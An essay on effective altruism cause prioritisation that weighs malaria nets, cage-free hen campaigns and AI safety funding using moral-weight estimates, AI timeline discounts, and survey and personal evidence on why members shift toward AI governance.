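Donors who dislike the risk of making no difference have good reason to consider what many donors would achieve together. If 10,000 donors each face Duffy's opening choice and all choose the safer option, together they save about 99,000 people. If they all take the gamble and the gambles are independent, about 9,900 of them save no one, but the other 100 or so save about 120,000 people. The group saves more people by gambling about 96% of the time. Someone who cares about the people in danger, and not about having personally rescued somebody, should judge the gamble by the group's total. Duffy grants something similar in a footnote, saying that a gift may have value as one necessary part of a larger effort that prevents a catastrophe.

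This works well for vaccine research, where teams' failures are largely independent, but less well for AI. If advanced AI turns out to be harmless anyway, none of the 10,000 donors to AI safety will have made a difference, and adding more donors doesn't spread that risk. It also doesn't help if they all rely on the same mistaken estimate. So the reply answers most of the worry about making no difference, but much less of the worry about ambiguity.

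The argument is stronger when the portfolio includes everything that philanthropists and governments fund. They already spend far more on health than on AI governance, so a donor who moves $10,000 from bed nets to AI governance barely changes the overall balance between safe and risky projects. If a large share of health donors did the same, the balance would shift, and children would go without nets so that the money could fund work that might fail.

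### Bed nets when AI may come soon

Short AI timelines may reduce the value of health charity, because a child saved now could die in an AI catastrophe a few years later. Rethink Priorities' 2026 model reduces the value of everything except AI work by whatever probability the user assigns to a near-term AI catastrophe. A 10 per cent risk raises the effective cost of saving a life from $5,000 to about $5,600, and a 50 per cent risk raises it to $10,000. This slightly overstates the loss, because the child would still have the years before the catastrophe.

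A person has to be very pessimistic about AI before malaria nets become a poor purchase. The level of risk from AI has a much larger effect on the value of work to reduce that risk. If a project can remove one hundredth of the risk, raising the risk from 1 per cent to 50 per cent makes the project fifty times as valuable, while it only about halves the value of a net. Someone who leaves malaria work because of short timelines should therefore have a reason to think they can reduce the risk, rather than only despair about the future.

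If AI goes well, a child who survives malaria in 2028 may live to enjoy an age of abundance, which makes saving her worth more. But development work that takes many years to help people loses expected value. Suppose better primary schools raise pupils' earnings once they start work, about 15 years from now, and there is a 40 per cent chance that by then AI has either killed everyone or made everyone rich. Extra earnings matter little in either case, so the schools lose roughly 40 per cent of their expected value. Malaria nets lose part of their value for the same reason, because GiveWell also counts the higher incomes of adults who avoided malaria as children.

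Timelines also affect when to give. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argues in the Asterisk discussion that if abundance is 10 or 20 years away, the case for spending philanthropic money now is much stronger, because fewer causes may need it later. Coefficient Giving reasons similarly about its health budget, although its leaders don't share the same timelines.

A much richer world might be more generous, but it would be rash to count on abundance from AI reaching the poorest people. Over four million children under five die each year in low- and lower-middle-income countries, and GiveWell notes that most of those deaths are preventable. The world can already afford to prevent them, but without the 2026 grant, 10 of the Congo's 26 provinces would have had no money for the next round of nets, which cost a few dollars each.

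### If a life costs $15,000

Money from AI may also raise the cost of saving a life. Smith cites an estimate that new donors from Anthropic and OpenAI could eventually give about $40 billion a year, which Berger compares to four or five Gates Foundations. Delo, a Slovenian newspaper, reports that the marginal cost of saving a child from disease or hunger could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more in the coming years. Berger regards this as good news. Charities fund the cheapest measures first, such as bed nets before malaria vaccines, so a higher cost would mean that fewer children are dying for lack of the cheap ones.

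The change has already begun on a small scale. In 2026, GiveWell lowered its minimum for funding a programme from 8 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark to 6 times. The weakest grant it will now make does a quarter less good per dollar than the weakest it would make before, though most of its programmes are well above that minimum. Even $15,000 would still be very little by the standards of rich countries. Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child’s life* puts the amount Britain is willing to spend to save one person at about $1 million.

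When saving a child's life becomes more expensive, work on catastrophic risk becomes more competitive for a donor choosing between causes. If the price rises from $5,000 to $15,000 a life, a project that reduces extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points could cost up to $12 billion, instead of $4 billion, and still match the health charities. But many of the same donors care about AI safety and will use up the best opportunities there too. If they triple the money in both fields and returns are logarithmic, the cost of further progress triples in both, and the comparison between them stays the same.

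## How the reasoning differs from the case for animal welfare

Singer's pond argument was about human strangers, but three years later he applied similar reasoning to other species. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he argues that if an animal can suffer, its suffering matters as much as the same amount of human suffering. Its species is no better a reason for ignoring that suffering than a person's race or sex would be. This doesn't mean treating a hen like a human being, since she has no use for a vote or a school.

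Effective altruists add that a vast number of animals are farmed and very little is spent on helping them. *The Humane League* (2025), a review by Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, reports 2.2 billion farmed animals in the United States. About 1.5 billion are chickens, more than four for every American. Worldwide, farmed shrimp outnumber chickens at any given time, according to Rethink Priorities' *Strategies for helping farmed shrimp*. Yet work against factory farming receives under $100 million a year, much of it from one funder. A commenter on *Cage-free in the US* thinks that if Open Philanthropy had disappeared in 2025, nobody would have replaced its funding.

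### From pledges to hens

The movement's best-known success against factory farming is the campaign to get laying hens out of cages. Campaigners ask a food company to stop buying eggs from caged hens. If it refuses, they organise petitions, protests and social-media campaigns until the company would rather pledge than keep fighting. According to Lewis Bollard (2019), who leads farm animal grantmaking at what is now Coefficient Giving, advocates won pledges between 2015 and 2017 from over 300 American companies with more than 240 million hens in their supply chains. *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) reports that over 2,700 companies worldwide had made such pledges by mid-2025.

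A pledge helps hens only once the company carries it out. The Humane League, an American charity that campaigns mainly for chickens, reports in its *Annual Report 2025* that companies have fulfilled 92 per cent of the pledges due by 2024. That is higher than the earlier forecasts collected in Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens’ welfare?*, which ranged from 48 to 84 per cent. But the rate counts pledges rather than hens, so a small restaurant chain's pledge counts as much as a large supermarket's.

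The rate will probably fall, because the most willing companies tend to go first. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* counts more than 1,000 pledges due in 2025 alone, and Animal Charity Evaluators found that most of those companies were not reporting progress. Walmart was the first to backtrack. In Britain, Which?'s *Retailers are still stocking eggs from caged hens* reports that Farmfoods dropped its pledge and Iceland and Heron Foods postponed theirs. Even so, 46.4 per cent of American laying hens now live outside cages.

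The Humane League's *Cost-effectiveness of THL’s corporate cage-free campaigns* turns such results into a figure per dollar:

hens spared per dollar = (hens covered by pledges × share fulfilled × share of the credit) ÷ cost of winning and enforcing the pledges

Suppose a company buys eggs from a million hens and 90 per cent of them leave their cages. If the charity spent $225,000 and takes half the credit, it spared 450,000 hens, or two per dollar. These inputs are invented, but the charity does estimate that its campaigns from 2015 to 2024 spared two hens per dollar. It has not published the underlying data because it fears people would misread them.

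Animal Charity Evaluators estimates that The Humane League's enforcement work helps about 11 hens per dollar. Much of the gap between this estimate and the charity's own comes from how each organization treats time. A farm that removes its cages houses one flock after another, but The Humane League counts only the immediate change. Other evaluators multiply that change by the number of years the campaign brought it forward. The Humane League declines to do this because it thinks hens would almost never leave their cages without campaigners. If that is right, each victory lasts longer than the other evaluators assume, and the charity's own figure is too low.

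Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities combined the two estimates for its 2026 fund, and explains how in the comments on *Cross-Cause Fund*. She multiplied The Humane League's figure by 6 to 15 to allow for the years gained, then cut the result by 70 per cent because the next dollar probably achieves less than past dollars did. She gave this and the other estimate equal weight and arrived at 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29. A commenter pointed out that the figure of 11 is also an average of past work and needs its own discount. This seems right, so 10 may be somewhat high.

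Cage-free reforms leave animal farming in place, and some advocates worry that "humane" labels will make shoppers complacent and help the industry survive. Animal Charity Evaluators takes this worry seriously but notes that reforms also raise producers' costs and make stronger laws easier to pass.

### How much a chicken counts

To compare freeing ten hens from cages with saving a child from malaria, a donor needs a moral weight, which is how much a chicken's welfare counts relative to a person's. The most widely discussed estimates come from Rethink Priorities, which studied 11 farmed species in 2021 and 2022. Its researchers assume that welfare consists entirely of good and bad experiences, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally in any species. Under these assumptions, species differ in their "welfare range", the distance between the best and worst an animal can feel at a given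 time.

Nobody can measure the intensity of a hen's pain directly, so the researchers searched the scientific literature for about 100 traits that might go with intense feelings, such as parental care or the ability to stop doing something that no longer earns a reward. They used several models to turn the traits into welfare ranges and combined the results with simulations. They then adjusted for the possibility that some animals experience time faster than people do, and for the chance that a species feels nothing.

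Rethink Priorities estimates how strongly animals can feel at one time, compared with people. Its median for chickens is 0.332 of the human range, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.002 to 0.869. For shrimp the median is 0.031, with an interval from zero to 1.149, which doesn't rule out that a shrimp feels more intensely than a person. The chicken figure doesn't make three chickens' lives worth one human life, because people live far longer.

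Rethink Priorities applies these figures to an example hen who is halfway to her worst possible state in a cage and a quarter of the way there in a cage-free barn. Each year in the barn instead of the cage therefore improves her welfare by a quarter of the negative half of her range. With a welfare range of 0.332, that improvement is worth 0.083 years of healthy human life (0.25 × 0.332). If a dollar buys ten hens a year out of the cage, the equivalent of a healthy human year costs about $1.20. Coefficient Giving will now pay up to $100 for a healthy year in its health programmes.

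The next table repeats the calculation for other welfare ranges. Its last column gives the price at which lowering the risk of human extinction by one basis point would do as much good per dollar as helping ten hens, counting only people alive today. Lowering the risk by that much saves 800,000 lives in expectation, or 32 million years of healthy life if each person has 40 healthy years left.

| Chicken's welfare range | Cost of a healthy year, 2 hens per dollar | Cost of a healthy year, 10 hens per dollar | Break-even price of a basis point, 10 hens per dollar |
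|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | $1,000 | $200 | $6.4 billion |
| 0.01 | $200 | $40 | $1.3 billion |
| 0.1 | $20 | $4 | $130 million |
| 0.332 | $6 | $1.20 | $39 million |
| 0.869 | $2.30 | $0.46 | $15 million |

At the median welfare weight, spending on hens does more good per dollar than reducing risk at any of the costs per basis point in the earlier comparison, including Lifland's $300 million for AI safety. At a weight of 0.01, AI safety at Lifland's cost does over four times as much good per dollar as spending on hens. At 0.002, spending on hens also falls below Coefficient Giving's standard for health projects. The order of the three causes can therefore depend on this weight, and the published interval for it has an upper end more than 400 times its lower end.

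Counting future generations can change the order again. On the smallest population estimate that Greaves and MacAskill use, AI safety saves a future life for $1, while providing the equivalent of 70 healthy years by helping hens costs about $84 at the median weight. With Thorstad's shorter future, the AI figure is $2,000, so helping hens is more cost-effective. Someone who moves from animal welfare to AI for cost-effectiveness is relying on a long future, a low weight for chickens, or a very low cost of reducing risk.

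*Reasons to be skeptical of Rethink Priorities’ Moral Weights* objects that Rethink Priorities' researchers chose the models and traits by their own judgment, in a field so young that specialists would probably give widely varying answers. Most traits are also matters of degree, but the researchers scored them as present or absent. The resulting weights rank bees above salmon, which the researchers themselves find implausible. They kept this result because they knew no principled way to correct it, and they call all the figures placeholders.

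They have a good defence against moderate doubts, though. They reckon dropping the assumption that only experiences matter might cut the figures by about two-thirds, which would still leave chickens at 0.11. They also see no good argument for putting the chance that chickens are sentient below 30 per cent. Reducing the weight a hundredfold requires rejecting the method altogether, for example by counting neurons instead.

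A donor can reasonably be fairly confident about hens, but shrimp welfare could be one of the best causes there is or nearly worthless. Vasco Grilo, who has made his own estimates of chicken campaigns, points out in the comments on the fund's launch that a shrimp has about a millionth as many neurons as a person. Using that ratio as the shrimp's weight would put it some 30,000 times below the median weight above, a difference of nine points on the 80,000 Hours scale.

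A donor's attitude to risk also matters. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* separates the chance that an animal's welfare matters at all from how much it matters if it does, and either can give the animal a low weight. If one chicken has a 50 per cent chance of feeling as much pain as a person and otherwise feels none, while another certainly feels half as much as a person, helping either has the same expected value. But a donor who wants to be sure of making a difference will prefer to help the second, because helping the first might achieve nothing.

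### Hens and future people

Hens and future people are neglected for much the same reason. Neither can vote, sue or buy anything, so governments and businesses have little reason to consider their interests. Animal advocates already believe that someone can matter a great deal without having any power, so they may find the argument from future generations easier to accept.

Most of the hens these campaigns help also don't exist yet. A laying hen lives a year or two on a farm, so a 2016 pledge with a 2025 deadline was for birds that hadn't hatched yet. If the change to cage-free barns affects which eggs hatch, it makes no particular hen better off on the strictest person-affecting views. Most advocates wouldn't conclude that the reform was pointless, so they can't easily use the same views to dismiss future people.

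The case against cages assumes less than the case against extinction. It requires only that a miserable life is bad for the animal living it. Someone can accept that while denying that the world loses anything when happy people are never born.

The two cases are also uncertain in different ways. With AI, the doubts are about how likely a catastrophe is and how much a grant can change those odds. With hens, the birds are already in cages, campaigners can count how many leave them, and there is strong evidence that cage-free hens suffer less. The main doubt is how much hens feel, which more counting can't settle. As with AI safety, donors can't reduce this doubt by funding many projects, because if hens feel nothing, every campaign is worthless.

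Cluelessness is a problem for animal work too. Grilo argued that changing how farms keep hens also changes how much feed the hens need, and so how much land farmers plough. The effect on ants and termites in the soil might outweigh the effect on the hens, and he didn't know whether it would be good or bad. Duffy answered that researchers lack a framework for modelling such effects. Grilo replied that Rethink Priorities does model the effects of catastrophe work more than 500 years ahead, which are also very uncertain. Duffy responded that people at least agree it would be bad if civilisation ended, whereas nobody knows whether the effect on soil animals is good or bad.

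Whatever model one uses, animals are suffering on farms now, while an AI catastrophe may never happen. Coefficient Giving says its grants have improved the lives of over 3 billion farm animals, and it projects another 10 billion over ten years if the reforms it helped win stay in place. An advocate who leaves farm animal work to prevent an AI catastrophe stops helping animals that certainly need it.

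### Would a surviving civilisation spread factory farming?

Some animal advocates question Duffy's assumption that the end of civilisation would be bad. Humanity keeps billions of animals in poor conditions today, and it may continue to do so if it survives for a million years or settles other planets. According to *What AI could mean for animals*, there is a good chance that the number of animals will become astronomically large. Longtermists consider extinction so terrible because the future could be so large, but that size could also make survival look worse if it means that many more animals live in poor conditions.

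Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 10 units and a 10 per cent chance that vast farms make it worth −100. The expected value of survival is 9 − 10 = −1. On those numbers, a project that only made survival more likely would do harm on average.

*How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* warns against relying on the argument that a rich and technically advanced society will give up farming animals because growing protein without them is more efficient. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as good as people at most intellectual tasks. A meat company, or a government that listens to farm lobbyists, might use such a system to find ways to farm more intensively. AGI could also lead farmers to replace cows with more "efficient" animals such as fish, which would mean farming many more animals for the same amount of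 food.

A better reply is to accept this danger and try to make the long-term future better as well as longer. In the example above, cutting the chance of the bad future from 10 to 5 per cent raises the expected value of survival from −1 to 4.5 (9.5 − 5). Finding asteroids can't reduce that chance, but AI governance might, because it affects whose values the most powerful AI systems serve. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* notes, for instance, that a worldwide dictatorship probably wouldn't devote much to the wellbeing of animals.

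It is also far from clear that animals would be better off without people. Wild animals would still suffer from disease, parasites and hunger, and only a civilisation could help them. An AI that had killed everyone might use sentient creatures for its own purposes. According to the same essay, human catastrophes would generally be catastrophes for animals too. That is plainly true of a nuclear war, but less obviously true of a virus that infects only people, because factory farming would end if it killed everyone.

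Killing everyone would be a monstrous wrong whatever happened to farming afterwards, so the objection doesn't make extinction acceptable. But it weakens the common assumption that survival is enough by itself. Anyone who takes animals seriously has to ask what kind of civilisation would survive, and this favours work on values and institutions over work that only keeps people alive.

### What to do if advanced AI comes soon

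An animal advocate who expects advanced AI within ten years could carry on as before, work on how AI systems treat animals, or join the general effort to make AI safe. The usual objection to carrying on is that pledges take a long time to help animals. Animal Charity Evaluators expects most of the benefits of The Humane League's work to arrive over the next 10 to 25 years. Suppose a campaign's benefits would be spread evenly over 20 years, but there is a 50 per cent chance that AI transforms farming after five years and eliminates the remaining 15 years of benefits. The campaign would then lose 37.5 per cent of its expected value (0.5 × 15/20).

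British egg farming shows how slow reform can be. Major retailers promised in 2016 to stop selling eggs from caged hens by the end of 2025. Defra, the British environment ministry, reports in its *De minimis assessment* that 17 per cent of the eggs passing through packing stations in late 2025 still came from "colony" cages, which are larger and better furnished than the old kind. The proposed ban on these cages would start in 2032, and transformative AI could arrive before then.

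*Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* therefore suggests, as one option, putting more effort into immediate results and less into results five or more years away. This counts against some cage-free work more than the rest. Forcing a company to keep an overdue promise can free hens within months, while a new pledge with a 2035 deadline may have no effect.

Rethink Priorities argues for keeping a large share of money in animal work. Its fund gives animal welfare 46 per cent, by a commenter's count, even after discounting the value of everything except AI work by 40 per cent. Marcus Davis, who heads the organisation, chose the discount after informally asking several people in cause prioritisation and AI, and calls it an approximation. He says that raising it to 90 per cent would send little more money to AI, partly because some of the moral views in the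 model rule out options with a low chance of success, however weak the alternatives are. On the figures above, a 90 per cent discount would raise the cost of gaining a healthy year through work on hens from $1.20 to $12, which is still cheap.

Davis adds that animal groups can change what they do, and that AI may make monitoring farm conditions much cheaper. The commenter who raised the question doubts that organisations adapt so easily. He is probably right about many of them, but donors can ask a group about its plans before giving.

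Others want advocates to influence AI itself. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* asks the reader to imagine leading the American animal protection movement in 1935, when farmers were first trying out battery cages. An advocate who foresaw what would follow could have acted before an industry depended on the cages. AI may be at a similar stage. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* warns that early systems could entrench the view of animals as resources before anyone can respond.

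Its proposals include reaching AI decision-makers in places such as the Bay Area and Beijing, adding animal-friendly text to models' training data, and getting animals' interests into regulation. Bollard suggested in *What could AI mean for animals?* that laboratories could tell the people who rate a model's answers to prefer the answers that harm animals least. When he wrote, the leading companies' mission statements did not mention animals. Anthropic has since included animal welfare among the considerations Claude is told to weigh in its constitution, though it is hard to know how much difference this makes.

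Animal advocates' work on AI is cheap and very neglected, but its results are much harder to see than those of getting hens out of cages. *The state of the AIxAnimals field* says that an ideal movement would have put at least 10 per cent of its funds into preparing for a fast AI takeoff. It also says it is understandable that the movement didn't, because advocates had little money or expertise to spare, and a dollar could instead keep a hen out of a cage for ten years. There is also a political risk, because if laboratories let outside groups lobby them over a model's values, meat producers can lobby too, and they have more money.

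The case for joining general AI safety or governance is that every other plan depends on it. If people lose control of AI, the laboratories' promises about animals will hardly matter. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* calls making AI safe for humans an "essential (though not sufficient)" step. It is not sufficient because an AI that obeys people who want cheap chicken could make farming worse for animals. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* describes the option more broadly as "all-inclusive AI safety", and also suggests protecting AI systems in case they turn out to be sentient.

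For an advocate who cares only about animals, moving entirely into general AI governance seems hard to justify on present evidence. Several hundred people already work in that field, and far fewer combine knowledge of AI with a commitment to animals, so the advocate would probably add more in the smaller field. The move makes more sense for someone who also cares about the human deaths a catastrophe would cause, or who has skills the larger field lacks.

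## Who changes cause, and what explains it

Many people have heard the arguments for AI governance and continued working against malaria or factory farming. Those who switched usually say that the arguments or the progress of AI convinced them, and they may be right about their own reasons. But a movement's priorities can also shift because people with one view join while people with another leave, or because funders create jobs in one field and not in others. Several surveys and a few personal accounts provide relevant evidence, but none was designed to distinguish between these explanations.

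### What the surveys found

The best figures on changes of cause come from Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, which reports on an annual questionnaire for members of the movement. That year's questionnaire asked whether they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had started with, and 42 per cent of the 1,944 people who answered said they did. Of the 784 who named the cause they had left, 57 per cent named global poverty and 11 per cent climate change. So roughly 450 people, or 23 per cent of everyone who answered, had moved away from poverty.

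When asked to pick one of five broad causes, 53 per cent of people who had changed cause chose the long-term future, which included catastrophic and existential risk. The published figures imply that roughly 32 per cent of people who had never changed cause chose it. About 41 per cent of all respondents chose the long-term future, 45 per cent of those had never changed cause, and people who had never changed made up 58 per cent of the sample (0.45 × 0.41 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.32). Global poverty had attracted far fewer people from other causes, since 84 per cent of those who chose it had never changed.

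Among changers who had started with poverty or animal welfare, AI was the most common top priority, but most had moved to other causes. Changers had been in the movement for an average of 3.6 years, compared with 3.2 for everyone else. If people changed at a steady rate, that gap should be wider, so a large share of the changes may happen soon after people join.

In 2015 global poverty was rated far above AI risk, but by 2024 AI risk and global health were level at the top of the ratings. About 1,850 people rated the causes in 2024, and around 70 per cent called AI a top or near-top priority, about the same share as for global health. Support for longtermist causes was strongest among people who described themselves as highly engaged in the movement. The 2022 figures below are from Elsey and Moss, in *EA Survey*, which had about 3,000 responses. "Near-term" means causes that mainly help people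 alive today, such as global health.

| | Less engaged | Highly engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Gave top rating only to longtermist causes, 2022 | 26% | 47% |
| Gave top rating only to near-term human causes, 2022 | 31% | 13% |
| Share of resources for longtermist causes, 2024 | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| Share of resources for near-term human causes, 2024 | 45.8% | 29.6% |

These surveys have serious limits. People choose whether to take part, and those who have left the movement mostly don't. Each round reaches a different set of people, so the surveys don't track the same members over time, and the 2019 question relied on respondents' memories. "Longtermist" is also a poor label for someone who expects an AI catastrophe within ten years. In 2024, respondents who rated AI highly gave much more to the longtermist category, but its description included catastrophic risks, so their answers don't show that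 they care about the distant future.

The most important limitation is that these questions measured opinions about resources and did not count moves into AI governance. A malaria researcher can rate AI first every year without changing careers. A University of Toronto team has interviewed dozens of effective altruists about how they choose causes and how the movement affects their careers, according to a forum message from Raina Rusconi, one of its researchers. Interviews should come closer to showing who changes cause and why, but because the team looks for participants on the movement's own forum, it will again hear mostly from people who stayed in the movement.

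### What people say changed their minds

Karnofsky (2016) included AI risk in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives the full account. He first heard about the risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, and found it fascinating. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group most associated with the idea, had no impressive endorsements from computer scientists. Karnofsky assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to make them. In 2012 he published his best guess at their reasoning: advanced AI might work as a tool rather than as an agent with its own goals.

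Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting people who worked in AI. He gathered that their colleagues didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger, and that many were uninterested and some were afraid of looking unserious. When Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it won a lot of praise. Stuart Russell agreed that the problem was real, and none of the AI researchers whose views Karnofsky saw used the tool argument. He concluded that the counterarguments he had imagined did not exist, and that no academic field had the expertise he had been deferring to.

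Karnofsky had accepted since 2007 that AI could become one of the most important developments in history, but he later changed his explanation of why other people were silent about it. He also came to trust effective altruists more, and resolved to give more weight to arguments that were getting serious attention among them. Concern for future generations played little part in his shift. Giving more weight to arguments that a group takes seriously is reasonable for one person who checks claims carefully, but if everyone in the group does this, its favourite ideas will seem better supported the more its members talk about them.

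Dylan Matthews made a similar mistake, by his own account, and took longer to correct it. In 2015, as a journalist, he went to one of the movement's conferences and was dismayed that most people there were talking about AI. He wrote in Vox that he feared for the movement, which could do enormous good for the poor but was letting a technology that didn't exist distract it. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026), he says he was obviously wrong. He had assumed that if AI mattered so much, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks those institutions are worse at prediction than he had thought, and he trusts the people who saw AI coming "much, much more".

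Yet Matthews has not become an AI specialist. He works on Coefficient Giving's fund for abundance and economic growth. Nadav Brandes still works in genetics, although he says in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that he was "totally wrong" to find the turn to AI off-putting. Berger was struck that people who expected human-level AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. But he runs an organisation that funds both bed nets and AI safety, so he could act on this without giving up either, which someone whose employer works on a single cause can't do.

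Abi Olvera's route came closer to a move from poverty into AI governance. She was a diplomat posted to west Africa, bewildered at how little people cared about the global poor, when she read a book about effective altruism. Within months she booked a flight to the movement's 2017 conference in California. By 2023 she was tracking which countries had rules on AI. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) presents AI safety as another result of asking how many people something would help and whether anyone else is already working on it, rather than as a conversion. She was writing in October 2026 to defend the movement from political attack, so she had a reason to emphasise continuity, but her account fits how cause neutrality is supposed to work.

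For some people an event mattered more than an argument. A London product manager who had given to GiveWell's charities since about 2015 started reading about pandemics when Covid arrived, and then about AI. He had a full-time job and two young daughters, and he spent 18 months taking courses, getting advice and applying for jobs before he found work at MATS, at a substantial cut in pay.

All of these people ended up content with their new views, which is probably one reason they told their stories. Someone who studied the case for AI and kept working on malaria has less to write about.

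### A failed switch, and two people who left

A software developer in Canada tried to move into AI governance but did not get a single interview. The developer, who had a first-class philosophy degree, was alarmed by GPT-2 in 2019 and by 2023 had decided that machine-learning researchers and officials were misunderstanding each other. The developer took a master's degree at a school with good government connections, wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for an AI crisis, and sent research summaries to a senior official. After graduating, the developer applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to every organisation that had a vacancy and links to a major international report on AI safety.

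People in the field kept praising the developer's qualifications. Looking back, the developer blames the difficulty of finding work on a small Canadian job market, a lack of hard policy experience, and the assumption that a clear need meant there would be jobs. A problem may be neglected because nobody pays people to work on it, so the neglect that makes a cause attractive can also make it hard to enter.

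Experienced professionals struggle with the move too. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy and operations, who called it the most complicated career change they had made. Experienced people from other causes may still be the most useful recruits, but only if someone recognises what they can do.

Other people left the movement altogether. *Why I'm leaving* (2024), an anonymous post, describes how its writer had liked the movement's concrete projects but watched attention move to existential risk, and then to research on hypothetical beings. The writer objected to raising expected value by accepting ever smaller probabilities in exchange for ever larger stakes, and planned to go on supporting projects with concrete results. One reader complained that the post offered no new evidence, which is true of its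 argument, but it is still a first-hand report of why somebody left.

Some people leave effective altruism for reasons other than AI. *Why I quit effective altruism and why Timothy Telleen-Lawton is staying* (2024) introduces a debate between two friends. The one who quit had earlier criticised the movement's vegan advocates for not seeking the truth, and she uses that criticism to explain why she became disillusioned with effective altruism. A researcher who knew only that she had stopped answering surveys might wrongly conclude that the movement's turn to AI had driven her away.

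### Argument or news?

Arguments about future generations do not seem to explain the recent rise of AI as a cause, because agreement with longtermism did not rise with it. In 2022, 46 per cent of respondents agreed that the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, and 37 per cent disagreed. By 2024 average agreement had fallen by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, while AI's rating had risen. Over the same two years biosecurity's rating fell and no other catastrophic risk's rating rose, although the longtermist argument also supports work on those risks.

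So something about AI itself probably changed people's minds. The 2022 survey ran in November and December, just as ChatGPT appeared, and the technology visibly improved over the next two years. This matches the personal accounts of Berger and Matthews, who cite AI progress and the people who predicted it. But far fewer people answered in 2024 than in 2022, so part of the change could come from differences in who took part.

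News can't explain the whole trend, because AI's rating had been climbing for years before ChatGPT. People who rated AI highly in those years had to rely more on arguments and on one another. According to Elsey and Moss, people who favour AI are more likely to say they are comfortable with low-probability, high-impact projects and with a real chance of achieving nothing. These attitudes are much more weakly associated with support for biosecurity or nuclear security. This suggests that how people reason about risk affects whether they favour AI, although people may become more comfortable with such projects after committing to AI.

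Members of the movement also seem unusually willing to change their minds. In a follow-up survey of about 600 people in the winter of 2023 to 2024, most said the movement's ideas had attracted them more than its causes had. When asked to imagine that it had ignored the causes that interested them most at the time, 57 per cent thought they would probably still have joined, while 32 per cent thought they probably wouldn't have. People who have since changed causes may overstate this in hindsight. But if even half of the 57 per cent are right, many people joined without a firm attachment to poverty or animals, and a good argument or a striking new model could persuade them to change cause.

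Being right about AI's progress is only part of the case for working on it. In a comment on Matthews's essay, a long-standing sceptic grants that the enthusiasts foresaw the technology but doubts that they have made anyone safer. He points out that films had been warning about hostile machines since the 1960s and that companies have commercial reasons to understand their own models. A former researcher at Giving What We Can, whose first concern was global health, replies that the movement has helped to create safety institutes, independent evaluators and training programmes. Another reader observes that these are steps towards safety but do not prove that it has been achieved.

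The sceptic is right that many of these accounts leave out a step. Faster progress is good evidence that AI is important and that time may be short, but it does little to show whether one more policy analyst would help. Rapid progress could make governance less tractable, if laws can't keep up. Someone who leaves malaria work after seeing a new model do something astonishing still needs a separate reason to think their work on AI governance will make a difference.

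### Who stays, and who gets more involved

A group's priorities can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 1,000 people join, of whom 600 favour poverty and 400 favour AI. If half the AI supporters become highly engaged but only a quarter of the poverty supporters do, the highly engaged members would include 200 AI supporters and 150 poverty supporters. AI supporters would then make up 57 per cent of highly engaged members, compared with 40 per cent of everyone who joined.

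There are good reasons to think something like this happens. Someone who wants to fight malaria can give to GiveWell's charities for life without attending a conference, whereas someone worried about AI may need the movement's courses, contacts and funders to find work on it. A community organiser commenting on *Why I'm leaving* says that members often make the same complaint and that many are already leaving. One reader replies that people can choose to follow more concrete projects, and another reports seeing very little longtermism because of whom they follow.

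Selection can't explain why people in 2019 said they had changed cause, since they were describing changes in themselves, but it does make their answers harder to interpret. Highly engaged members were more likely than others to have switched. That could mean that deeper involvement exposes people to better arguments, or that people who come round to AI find more reasons to stay involved. Some people who tried AI and gave it up may also have left before the survey, in which case it would have missed many moves away from AI while still counting moves towards it.

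Rethink Charity tried to separate these influences statistically. Members of LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, were 20 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future, after allowing for other characteristics. People who had come to the movement through The Life You Can Save were 16 points more likely than others to choose global poverty. But the model explained only about 15 per cent of the variation, so individual judgement may also matter a lot.

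More recently, some people have arrived with AI already in mind. *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* is a web designer's account of doing so. She was worrying about her own trade in late 2025 when she came across a recommended video about AI catastrophe. She read further, took an introductory course on effective altruism, and then started volunteering for AI safety groups. She didn't leave another cause. If many newcomers are like her, AI's share of the movement will grow even if no more people switch from poverty or animal welfare work.

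### Jobs, grants and career advice

A funder can change what people work on without persuading them of anything. Someone who considers malaria and AI equally important will take whichever job exists, and Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI more than doubled in 2025. The organiser who commented on *Why I'm leaving* also complains that funding decides which projects go ahead, and that newcomers who arrive through 80,000 Hours feel they must work on AI to have any impact.

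In the 2019 data, people who had received coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future, with a confidence interval from 7 to 23. This difference probably reflects both the effect of the coaching and the selection of who received it, since people who already favoured AI may have been more likely to apply or to get a place. The organiser says that coaching was easier to get for people who wanted longtermist work, and 80,000 Hours says that by 2025 its advisers were giving priority to people interested in AI risk.

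80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 while still advising on many others. In March 2025 it announced, in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that it would put its proactive effort into helping the arrival of human-level AI go well. It thought such AI was plausible by 2030 and that there was limited time to influence it before laws and norms were in place. It would keep its old articles on other causes online and still list other roles on its job board, with a higher bar, but would do little or no new research into careers outside AI.

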